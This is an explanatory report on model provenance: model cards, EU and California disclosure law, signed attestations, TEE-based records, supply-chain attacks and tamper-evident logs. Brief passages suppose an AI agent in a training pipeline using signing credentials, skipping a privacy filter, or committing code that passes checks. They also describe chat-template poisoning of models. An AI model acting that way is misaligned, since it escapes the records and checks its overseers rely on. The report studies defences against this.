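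A program can introduce errors into a model card even when it copies its sources correctly. Suppose it writes the card for candidate 27 from the run record. It copies the 82.7% score from the search, although the model scored 80% on the fresh questions. The card lists only datasets A and B because the script never declared the third. If the program takes the safety section from P's card, it may present tests of P as tests of the released model. A language model asked to describe dataset B might also invent a detail, calling the answers "human-written" because most sample answers are.

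Automated completeness scores don't detect false entries. OWASP's AIBOM Generator, for example, builds a CycloneDX file from a model's Hugging Face page and scores how many fields it has filled, so a false dataset name raises the score as much as a true one. A better generator would link each statement to the artifact that supports it, as Yin and colleagues proposed for claims in AI-written research. It would also distinguish "none" from "not recorded", so that a model card doesn't list "no personal data" when nobody checked.

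Gebru and colleagues opposed any automation of datasheets because they wanted the people who create a dataset to think about its risks while answering the questions. This objection is strong for intended use and ethical risks, which are judgements that the run record doesn't contain. It is much weaker for digests, library versions and scores, because copying these by hand has no benefit and risks typing errors. A sensible pipeline would generate the factual fields and leave the judgements to a named person.

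### Apache Sourcelume

Even an honest list of datasets is hard to check if each publisher describes its data differently. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, November 2026) describes Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project that aims to standardise these descriptions. Nierbeck and Goodyear cite a 2024 audit that found licences missing for over 70% of the datasets on popular hosting sites.

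Sourcelume has separate records for datasets and models. A dataset record covers the dataset's origin, its licence and the chain of people or organisations that have held it. The project tested these records on Mímir, a public Danish training corpus, and checked each dataset's entry against the tables in the corpus's own report. A model record refers to dataset records by fixed identifiers and gives the number of tokens from each dataset and that dataset's share of the total. A registry stores both types of record and lets other programs retrieve them.

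The publisher must also choose one of three levels of disclosure: complete, partial or undisclosed. For the released model in the example, a simplified record might contain:

```
model         customer-answers 1.0
dataset A     9.1 million tokens, 61%
dataset B     5.8 million tokens, 39%
disclosure    partial
```

The shares differ from the 70:30 ratio in the settings because that ratio is based on examples, while Sourcelume counts tokens. The level is "partial" because the company does not know what data P's publisher used to train it. P was probably trained on vastly more text than was used for fine-tuning, so the two datasets are a tiny part of the model's total training data.

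Nierbeck and Goodyear avoid this difficulty by publishing a sample project with a very small model, whose data one team can document from the start. This can show that the format works, but for a large model, the harder problem is collecting accurate entries from hundreds of sources. Sourcelume makes claims easier to compare, but someone still has to compare them. It doesn't certify licences or verify publishers' lists. Its records cover data, so an auditor would need other records for the code, the runs and the selection.

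### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets separate documentation requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Some of these documents are public, but most go only to regulators or business customers.

| Document | Who can see it | How long to keep it | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Authorities | 10 years after release | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
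| Logs that a high-risk system creates in use | The companies that make and use it; authorities on request | At least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | 10 years under a voluntary code | 2 August 2025 |
| Information for companies that build on a general-purpose model | Those companies | 10 years under the same code | 2 August 2025 |
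| Summary of a general-purpose model's training content | Anyone | The Act sets no period | 2 August 2025 |

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* keeps 2 August 2025 as the start date for the duties on general-purpose models. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers of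 general-purpose models since August 2026.

Annex IV of the Act requires something fairly close to a lineage record for high-risk systems. The provider must describe the steps used to develop the system and any pre-trained systems from other companies. It must also describe where the training data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data, and why it made its main design choices. A responsible person must date and sign the test reports, so a fully unattended pipeline could not complete the file.

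The list does not explicitly include rejected candidates. A regulator could argue that selecting candidate 27 was a main design choice that the provider must explain, but the provider could answer with one sentence about accuracy. The logging duty doesn't require records of the rejected candidates, because it covers events while a system operates, such as the inputs that led to a match, not the training runs that produced the system.

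For general-purpose models, the technical documentation covers the training process, the data and how the provider obtained it, the computing power and the energy used. The public summary is much less detailed. The Commission's template requires a provider to name the largest public datasets it used and the top 10% of the domains it scraped, by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer domains. The template also covers models the provider used to generate synthetic data, which could reveal a teacher model that would not appear in a list of datasets.

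The company in the example would probably have few of these duties. Answering questions about orders isn't normally a high-risk use. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third as much computation as the original training. For an automated search, the outcome could depend on whether the discarded runs count. If each run takes 1% as much computation as training P, candidate 27 is far below the threshold, but the 40 runs together are above it.

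### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 covers more companies but requires less detail. Since 1 January 2026, a developer that offers a generative AI system to people in California has had to post a summary of the training data on its website. The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies (the newsletter Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). It also applies to companies that fine-tune someone else's model (the lawyers Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, 2026).

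The customer-service company would therefore have to publish a summary if it serves Californians. The law lists 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, size and type, any purchases or licences, personal information, cleaning, and collection dates. For example, the company would have to disclose that dataset A contains personal information and that it obtained B from a supplier. If a language model wrote B, the summary would have to mention synthetic data, but the topics don't include the name of that model or of P.

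The law also requires a summary before each substantial update. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial update if it materially changes how the system works or performs. If a pipeline releases versions every few hours, as Cursor's can, a person or program has to decide which releases qualify. The summary might hardly change between versions, since it describes the data in broad terms.

Existing summaries are broad. Popular AI reports that OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into categories such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, with collection starting around 2018. Such a summary gives an illustrator at most a few leads on whether a model trained on a particular drawing.

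xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, went to court to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, and that the law's demands are too vague. It also argues that making it reveal trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. Even a partial list of sources, in its view, could tip off rivals about which data to collect.

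California replies that the law requires only high-level facts about a product and that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The state told the appeals court that transparency serves "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. It also argues that the summaries help people compare systems and see where a model's biases might come from.

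In March 2026, district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. One of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law remains in force, and the constitutional questions are still open because the appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law during the case.

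A summary as broad as OpenAI's reveals little to competitors, which weakens the trade-secret claim, but it is also of little use to the public. If California required developers to name individual datasets, the summaries would be more useful and xAI's objection would be stronger.

### Proposals to disclose automated AI research

Neither AB 2013 nor the EU's public summary shows how much of a model's development was done without people. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that major US developers disclose whether, and how much, they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the aim as giving the government a closer look at AI's role in this work.

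In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation set out a detailed plan in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). A developer would have to file reports if it had trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Only a handful of companies meet both conditions. They would report every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a major change in how much of their research is automated. This schedule is based on the one for reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

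The reports would include figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of autonomous outputs that a person has reviewed. They would also state whether reviewers can intervene before a result enters further research, and whether they have enough time and information to judge it. Developers would have to keep the underlying records and let the regulator inspect them. They would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for truthful disclosures or honest mistakes that they correct.

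The reports would reach regulators earlier than a model card could. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that companies often use new models internally for AI research before releasing them. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* also recommends a federal transparency law, voluntary publication by companies and protection for whistleblowers.

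The trade-secret objection is serious here, because a company's research methods may be worth more than a list of its data sources. To address this, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes keeping the reports confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public would see only summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight, and combined figures for the whole industry. But there are so few companies that each could subtract its own numbers from a total and learn something about the others. The public would also have to trust the regulator to read the confidential reports and act on them.

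Industry also complains about having to comply with several sets of rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that companies have asked for a single federal standard instead of different state ones. Under the plan, a company that met the federal rule would also satisfy any state rule that covered the same conduct and was no stricter, but states could still impose stricter rules. The reporting itself may not be very costly, since companies' job schedulers already record who or what used each processor, but counting human reviews would take new work.

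Definitions may be a harder problem than cost. In the example, suppose an engineer checks candidate 27 before release and nobody checks the other 39. The share of outputs that a person checked is 100% if the company counts only released models and 2.5% if it counts all 40 candidates. If the engineer also approved the search before it began, the company might say that none of the computing was autonomous, even though an agent launched every run. The plan leaves these rules to a regulator, and the reports will be comparable only if every developer has to use the same rules.

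The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, introduced in Congress in March 2026, deals with parent models more directly. It would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for public information about training data and methods (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that anyone who builds on a covered model would have to link to its disclosures and follow the rules for any significant retraining. If P were a covered model, the company would have to provide the link that most publishers on Hugging Face leave out. The bill would protect small companies and researchers, so a reader might be able to trace a model back to a large developer but not past a small one.

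## Signed statements about how a model was made

Anyone with edit access can change a model card, and most cards identify the model only by name. An attestation is harder to misuse because its signature covers the whole text and its digest identifies the exact model file.

### A statement about candidate 27

Several signing schemes for models build on in-toto, a software security framework. Its *Statement layer specification* defines a statement with a subject, which lists the digests of the artifacts it describes, and a predicate, which holds the claims about them. A separate predicate type field identifies the format of those claims.

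A statement about training run 27 might look like this, with invented values. (Real statements are JSON files and use web addresses to identify formats and build systems.)

```
subject
  weights27                sha256 c83f...
predicateType              SLSA provenance, version 1
predicate
  buildDefinition
    buildType              fine-tuning job
    externalParameters     repository: customer-models
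                           settings file: settings27
    resolvedDependencies   code         gitCommit 4b1d9e0
                           parent P     sha256 91ac...
                           dataset A    sha256 3e5a...
                           dataset B    sha256 b7d0...
  runDetails
    builder                company-training-service
    started, finished      2 March, 14:02 and 16:41
    byproducts             training log   sha256 60f2...
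```

The predicate follows a format from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security guidelines for building software. A build normally turns source code into a program, but the same format can describe a training run. The external parameters are the choices open to whoever launches the job, and the resolved dependencies are the files the job fetched. The builder is the system that ran the job and wrote the statement. Byproducts are extra files that may help a later investigation.

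The builder puts the statement and its signature in an envelope. *Sentry* (2025), which describes a system for authenticating datasets and models, adds an outer wrapper called a Sigstore bundle. The bundle also holds the certificate or public key, so one file contains everything a verifier needs except the artifact.

Under the in-toto specification, a statement can list several digests of the same file, computed with different hash functions, and the file counts as a match if any one of them agrees. Researchers have produced two different files with the same digest under SHA-1, an old hash function. A verifier that still accepts SHA-1 could therefore accept one such file in place of the other, even if the statement also lists a stronger digest. The specification leaves it to the statement's producer and verifier to agree on acceptable functions.

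The statement covers one run, so the 39 rejected candidates don't appear in it. The byproducts field could hold the digest of the selection log, but SLSA advises against listing every intermediate file there. A complete signed history would require a statement for each of the 40 runs and another for the selection, with all 40 score files among the selection's inputs.

### Checking the statement against a policy

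A signature protects nobody until someone checks it, and the verifier needs a policy to check it against. The procedure in SLSA's *Build* starts with a list of trusted builders and their keys. Applied to the example, the company's release program would take these steps:

| Step | Check | Problem it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A key on the trusted list made the signature | A forged statement |
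| 2 | The weights file has the digest c83f... | Replaced weights |
| 3 | The predicate type is SLSA provenance | A different kind of statement, such as a test report |
| 4 | The builder is the company's training service | A model trained on someone's own machine |
| 5 | The repository is the official one, and there are no unexpected parameters | Training code from an unofficial copy |
| 6 (optional) | P, A and B are on the approved list | An unapproved parent model or dataset |

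SLSA also rates builders. At level 2, a verifier can detect changes made to the artifact or statement after the build. At level 3, the builder must also protect the build and the signing key from outside attackers. Level 3 doesn't cover malicious insiders at the organisation that runs the builder, so the verifier has to decide whether to trust that organisation.

Step 5 is difficult when an AI agent writes the settings. A verifier can't sensibly approve a long list of parameters that differs on every run, so SLSA recommends keeping changeable details in the source repository and recording only the repository's name. This is reasonable if someone protects the repository. SLSA's threat model for this step assumes an attacker who can start builds but can't write to the repository. The agent in the example can do both, so code it committed a minute earlier would pass. The company would also need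 rules about who reviews commits. Version 1.2 of SLSA added separate levels for source code, which could support such rules.

Step 6 can miss an undeclared dataset, because SLSA requires only a best effort at a complete list of dependencies, even at level 3. The training service could reduce this risk by giving each job access only to files that the service has already listed.

### What each scheme proves

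OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, supports the narrowest claim, that a certain identity signed these files and nobody has changed them since. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signing program computes a digest of every file in the release, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer. It lists these digests in a manifest, signs the manifest and stores the result in a separate file, leaving the model itself unchanged.

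A signature needs to cover every file in a release because the weights aren't the only part that affects a model's behaviour. A chat template, for example, wraps a user's message in further text before the model receives it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack that uses templates and works when publishers sign only the weights. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers of open models rarely do this, according to the paper.

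Sigstore deals with the keys. A company may keep the same private key for years, and anyone who copies it can sign in the company's name until someone notices. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends a different process for training pipelines:

1. The training job proves its identity to Sigstore with a token from a login provider.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that connects a new public key to that identity and expires soon afterwards.
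3. The job signs the model with the matching private key.
4. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, so a verifier can confirm years later that the signing took place before the certificate expired.

The identity can belong to a training job instead of a person. An auditor could then distinguish a model that the training service signed from one that an engineer signed by hand. The company can also watch the log for models that a rogue employee signs in its name. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Position* that publishers could also use Sigstore to prove properties of their datasets.

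The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed a format for recording the history of photographs and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends it to models. A signed C2PA manifest lists a file's ingredients, so the manifest for candidate 27 would name P, A and B. The guidance also recommends a manifest for each training checkpoint, with the previous checkpoint and the dataset as ingredients. A reader could then trace two later releases to the checkpoint they share.

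LoRA adapters are awkward to describe in a C2PA manifest because an adapter doesn't work without its parent model. The manifest can present the adapter as a fine-tuned model, but readers then have to know that they also need the parent. It can instead present the adapter and parent as two models working together, which is clearer but lists the parent twice. The choice matters to an auditor because the parent's signature remains valid however much the adapter changes the parent's behaviour.

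| Scheme | What a valid signature supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OMS | This identity signed these files, and they are unchanged | How anyone made them |
| SLSA provenance | This builder recorded these inputs for this file | Inputs missing from the list |
| C2PA manifest | This signer declared these ingredients | Whether the signer observed the work |
| Sigstore certificate | This account requested the signature | Whether its owner controlled the account |

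### The claimant model

All four schemes depend on someone's word. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, makes this explicit in CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which recommends the "claimant model". Under this approach, every claim about a model ends with the phrase "as attested by identity A". CoSAI distinguishes three types of claim, and each could apply to the example:

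- An integrity claim: candidate 27 has the digest c83f..., as attested by the company.
- A provenance claim: candidate 27 came from this training script with inputs P, A and B, as attested by the training service.
- A property claim: candidate 27 answered 80% of 1,000 new questions correctly, as attested by an outside laboratory.

A customer first decides whose claims to accept and then checks the signatures. A valid signature shows whose key signed the claim. If the claim proves false, the customer can stop trusting the key's owner, who can't easily deny having made it. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

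When different organisations sign different claims, a customer could accept the company's word for the digest but insist on an independent laboratory for the safety tests. An attacker would also have to compromise several organisations to fake the whole record.

The claimant model is weaker where nobody can discover a lie. A customer can repeat a test to check the 80% score, but can't use the weights to check that the company trained on A and B alone. Losing trust is also a small penalty for someone who created their account last week. The claimant model therefore works best with established identities and claims that outsiders can test.

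If a company signs a model only at publication, an insider could alter the weights between training and publication, and the signature would still be valid. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and considers a second signature at publication worthwhile.

### Twelve claims and a gate

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists the claims a company should require before it lets a model into its systems, six about training and six about release. The entries below are invented.

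| Group | Claim | Entry for candidate 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data lineage | Digests of A and B; 70:30 sampling |
| Training | Code lineage | train.py, commit 4b1d9e0 |
| Training | Software environment | Docker image 83fa...; library versions |
| Training | Hyperparameters | Digest of the settings and random seed |
| Training | Computing hardware | Digest of the processor type and driver version |
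| Training | Run details | Start and end times; digests of the log and weights |
| Release | Identity | customer-answers 1.0, c83f... |
| Release | File format | One that can't run code when it loads |
| Release | Embedded code | None |
| Release | Scan results | Malware scan, with the scanner's version |
| Evaluation (part of release) | Test summary | Digests of the test results |
| Release | Permissions needed | One graphics processor; no internet access |

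The training claims are in-toto statements signed through Sigstore, and the release claims go into a CycloneDX file with their evidence. Recording only a digest of the settings keeps them confidential, but an auditor must then ask the company for the settings before checking them. Neither group of claims includes the rejected candidates, so a model could satisfy all twelve claims without any record of how it was selected.

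A program that Tan and colleagues call a promotion gate checks the claims and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In their example, a team downloads a model from a public site. The file has no signing identity, and its format allows code to run when the file is loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records the missing claims and possible remedies, such as converting the file to a safer format. If an optional trial in an isolated environment reveals suspicious network connections, the gate blocks the model.

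This is a position paper that proposes experiments but has no results yet. One planned measurement is how often the gate quarantines harmless models. That rate would matter a lot for an unattended pipeline, because a quarantined parent model could stall an overnight search until someone reviews it.

### Atlas: records signed inside protected hardware

In the example, the training service vouches for run 27, but whoever controls the service's computers could alter the run or its record. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system developed at Intel Labs to address this problem. The paper covers the case where a company hires a cloud provider to train its model, and the company, the provider or the site that hosts the files may be dishonest.

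Atlas runs the pipeline inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer. As a TEE starts, the hardware computes digests of the software it loads and signs a report of those digests with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can check the report to learn which software started, without trusting the computer's owner. The isolation also makes it much harder for the owner to read the data or interfere with the program.

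The first part of Atlas is measurement. A program called the attestation client computes the digest of every artifact that enters or leaves the pipeline. During training, it also monitors changes to the weights, hyperparameters and configuration.

Atlas requires a signed record for every transformation, whether it cleans data, trains a model or evaluates one. When the transformation finishes, the client records the inputs, the outputs and the system that ran it, then signs the record with a key generated inside the TEE.

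Each record also contains the digests of the records for its inputs, which joins them into a chain. For candidate 27, a shortened chain might be:

```
record 1   clean data   in: raw conversations        out: dataset A
record 2   train        in: P, A, B, SHA-256(record 1)   out: weights27
record 3   evaluate     in: weights27, test set,
                            SHA-256(record 2)        out: scores27
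```

If someone later edits record 1 to hide a filtering step, its digest no longer matches the digest stored in record 2. The forger would have to replace record 2 as well, then record 3, and would need valid signatures for all of them. Atlas also stores the records in a transparency log based on Sigstore's Rekor, where such replacements would be visible.

Verification has three stages:

1. The verifier checks that the expected parties signed the records and that each artifact has its expected digest, which Atlas calls a golden value.
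2. It checks the TEE reports to confirm that the expected software ran.
3. It follows the chain back as far as its policy requires.

Atlas runs these checks whenever a pipeline takes in an artifact, so a bad dataset can be stopped before training begins. It saves the results so that it doesn't have to recheck artifacts that haven't changed, which would help with the example's 40 runs because they all use the same P, A and B.

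Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype for the pipeline system Kubeflow, using records in C2PA format and TEEs based on Intel's TDX. In one case study, they fine-tuned BERT, an older and fairly small language model. In the other, they fine-tuned versions of a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, based on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. The prototype added less than 8% to training time in all tests, and most of the added time went to producing manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and reusing earlier results cut it by up to half.

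This overhead looks acceptable, but Spoczynski and colleagues describe their performance tests as preliminary. They argue from the design that the system is secure, and report no experiment in which someone tried to tamper with a run. In the prototype, verification runs in the same component that collects the records. A real deployment would need a separate verifier.

Atlas assumes that the verifiers, the model's users and the organisation running the log are honest. It also assumes sound key management and correctly working hardware. Atlas compares artifacts with the golden values, so if the company registers the digest of a poisoned dataset as the expected value, the dataset passes.

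The largest technical gap is limited support for attesting GPUs and other accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation in training. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge this limit, although Atlas does protect data moving between the main processor and the GPU. They expect confidential computing on GPUs, which extends TEE isolation to those chips, to improve coverage. They leave support for training across many machines, each with its own TEE, to future work, though large models need this as well as accelerator support.

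A TEE doesn't make the software inside it trustworthy. If the agent in the example writes a script that skips the privacy filter, Atlas can record which script ran, but someone still has to read the script to find the omission. Proofs of training address the separate problem of confirming that a recorded run would produce the recorded weights.

### Valid signatures on malicious software

An attack on ordinary software shows how these schemes can fail. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the identity of TanStack, a collection of web development tools. According to SLSA (2026), their code ran inside the project's automated release system and took its temporary credentials. The packages carried provenance statements that pointed to the correct repository and workflow. The credentials' short life did not stop the attack, because the attackers used them before they expired.

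The training script an AI agent writes may run in the same job that holds the signing credentials, so the agent might be able to use them without stealing them. Signing should therefore happen in a separate job that the agent's code can't reach.

Microsoft (2026) found that attackers had used a stolen access token to add unauthorised code to another open-source project, AsyncAPI. The release system built and signed packages from that code, and its signed statements correctly identified the source. An honest training service would likewise sign the exact digest of dataset B even if the supplier had poisoned it.

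Provenance can help investigators trace an attack that it didn't prevent. In 2024, attackers put malicious code into releases of Ultralytics, a popular AI library. PyPI (2024), which distributes Python software, reports that the attestations and Sigstore's logs showed that the first malicious packages came through the project's usual release workflow. Investigators could therefore concentrate on the source code and the build process, and traced the attack to a cache of files used during the build.

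A successful attack on a TEE could let the attacker sign false records that appear to come from protected hardware.

### The step after the signature

Even an accurate, well-protected signed statement may apply to a different file from the one people use. Many people who run language models on their own computers download a quantized copy, often made by a third party. The original publisher's signature covers only the full-precision weights. The third party can sign the copy, but that proves only who made it. To confirm that the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the quantization and compare digests.

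For *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) selected the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. GGUF is a common format for quantized models. Two of the repositories contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded the full build environment, which includes the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings. A verifier therefore couldn't reproduce any of them from the recorded inputs. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. The source weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of the repositories.

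Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the model cards, they reproduced none of the files in a popular 4-bit format. After adding a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the weights, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on x86 processors and five of eight on Arm processors.

Liu and Tsai recommend that verifiers require exact reproduction rather than accept a nearly identical copy. Different computers can produce slightly different files, and in Liu and Tsai's tests, tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as this ordinary variation. Their statistical check also missed a carefully targeted change. One compiler setting made the output identical on every platform they tested and raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.06%. Exact reproduction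 still wouldn't expose an original model designed to misbehave after quantization, because a faithful copy would contain the same flaw.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used OMS to sign all of its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. Users can check the signatures with free software and NVIDIA's public certificate. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature protects the file on its way to the user but reveals little about training. This practice corresponds to the first of CoSAI's three maturity levels, basic integrity. The second level links a model's signature to those of its parent models and datasets, and the third adds detailed provenance that software can check against a policy.

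Google and the model-sharing site Kaggle tested a prototype, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), in which the site automatically signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload. This is simpler for publishers because they don't have to manage keys, which should help adoption. However, the signature identifies the person who uploaded the model, who may not have trained it. OpenSSF has also pointed out that sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face don't show whether an uploaded model matches what its training was meant to produce.

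Signature verification has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that operators still have to set up verification by hand on the servers that download and run models. Signed lineage also requires companies to cooperate. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a deployed model may involve data suppliers, the parent model's creator, a company that does the fine-tuning and another that runs the final model. Current methods become much more complex as the number of signers grows.

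Sun and Evans (October 2026), two researchers at Dell, wrote that AI models still fell outside established provenance frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto. They identified four gaps: fragmented lineage, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned models, and pipeline histories that someone could alter undetected. Their pipeline combines existing tools to address these gaps. It turns events from MLflow and OpenLineage into signed records and detects stages that are unverified or out of order.

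## Append-only logs that reveal tampering

A signature exposes changes by anyone who lacks the signing key, but the key's owner can sign a new version of a record and destroy the old one. After a complaint about candidate 27, for example, the company could replace its signed statement about dataset B, and the new signature would verify. An append-only log makes this kind of replacement detectable. New entries go only at the end, and a short digest of the whole log changes if anyone alters, removes or reorders an earlier entry.

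### Hash chains and outside timestamps

The simplest log of this kind is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the digest of the one before, much as Atlas links its records. If record 1 describes candidate 1 and so on, the chain for the example is:

```
C₁  = SHA-256(record 1)
C₂  = SHA-256(C₁, record 2)
C₃  = SHA-256(C₂, record 3)
...
C₄₀ = SHA-256(C₃₉, record 40)
```

An edit to one record therefore changes every later link. If someone raises the score in record 14, an auditor who has kept only C₄₀ can recompute the chain from the records and see that it ends in a different value.

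However, the company controls the whole chain, so it can edit record 14 and recompute C₁₄ to C₄₀ in a fraction of a second, leaving no broken links. Only someone who holds a digest from before the edit can detect the change, so the company has to send its latest digest to outsiders regularly.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes how to timestamp a document without fully trusting the service that does it. The method is modelled on the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. A client sends the document's digest to the timestamping service. The service returns a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, the digest and details of the previous client's request, and later tells the client who made the next request.

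These links limit what a dishonest service can do. It can't give a document a future date, because the certificate would have to include requests that nobody has made yet. It can't back-date one either, because other clients already hold the certificates issued after the false date, and those don't contain the document's digest. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, then the client after that. Haber and Stornetta concede that the service could still fabricate a run of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

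The interval between timestamps matters for a pipeline because if the company sends out a digest every midnight, it can still rewrite at 11 p.m. anything it recorded that day. A timestamp also shows only that a record existed by a certain time, so the company might have written it a year earlier. Haber and Stornetta note that a timestamp rules out both earlier and later creation dates if timestamping is part of creating the document. A pipeline could get close to this by deriving each run's random seed from the log's latest digest. If an auditor repeated the run with that seed and got the same weights, the run must have started after the digest existed.

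### A Merkle tree over eight records

To check one record in a hash chain, an auditor needs every later entry as well. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a log that needs far less. It uses a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until a single digest, the root, remains. Suppose the company's log holds these eight records:

| Position | Record |
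|---|---|
| 0 | Search plan |
| 1 | Digest of parent model P |
| 2 | Digest of dataset A |
| 3 | Digest of dataset B |
| 4 | Start of run 27 |
| 5 | End of run 27, with the digest of its weights |
| 6 | Score of candidate 27 |
| 7 | Selection of candidate 27 |

The tree over them is:

```
                     root
                /            \
          h0123                h4567
         /     \              /     \
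      h01       h23        h45       h67
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
```

In the bottom row, h0 is the digest of record 0, h1 the digest of record 1, and so on. Every digest above that row is computed from the two below it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies nearly the same tree for public logs of the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. In that tree, a 0 byte goes before each record and a 1 byte before each pair of digests, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as a record.

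Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to confirm that the log contains the record of dataset B. The log's operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of three digests: h2, h01 and h4567. The auditor then computes:

```
h3    = SHA-256(0, record 3)
h23   = SHA-256(1, h2, h3)
h0123 = SHA-256(1, h01, h23)
root  = SHA-256(1, h0123, h4567)
```

If the result equals the root the auditor already had, record 3 is in the log at that position, and the auditor has confirmed this without reading the other seven records. To make a different record pass this check, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same digest.

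A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor first visited when the log had six records, before the pipeline scored candidate 27, and kept the root from that day. The operator now supplies h0123, h45 and h67:

```
old root = SHA-256(1, h0123, h45)
h4567    = SHA-256(1, h45, h67)
new root = SHA-256(1, h0123, h4567)
```

Both roots have to match the ones the auditor holds. If the company had edited record 3 between the visits, h0123 would have changed, and no single value of h0123 could produce both roots.

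Doubling the number of records adds one digest to an inclusion proof. For a million records, the proof has about 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and a consistency proof has at most one more digest. Crosby and Wallach tested their design on 80 million events from server logs. A proof for a randomly chosen event took about 3 KB, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB. Their prototype spent most of its time on signatures and still added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for a pipeline that trains 40 models overnight.

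The design assumes that the operator may be entirely dishonest, but it protects nobody unless someone asks for proofs. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will ever check a particular root can falsify the entries under it without risk.

### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs, which is called a split-view attack. Suppose the company shows a regulator a log with 40 candidates and shows its customers one with five. Both logs are append-only and every proof verifies, so the readers won't notice the difference until they compare roots. Laurie and colleagues warn that this attack can defeat Certificate Transparency's own checks, and that readers therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

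One defence is to publish each root where everyone will see the same one. Crosby and Wallach suggested a newspaper. A faster method uses witnesses, which are independent programs that each store the last root they signed for a log. When the operator sends a new root with a consistency proof, the witness countersigns the root only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one.

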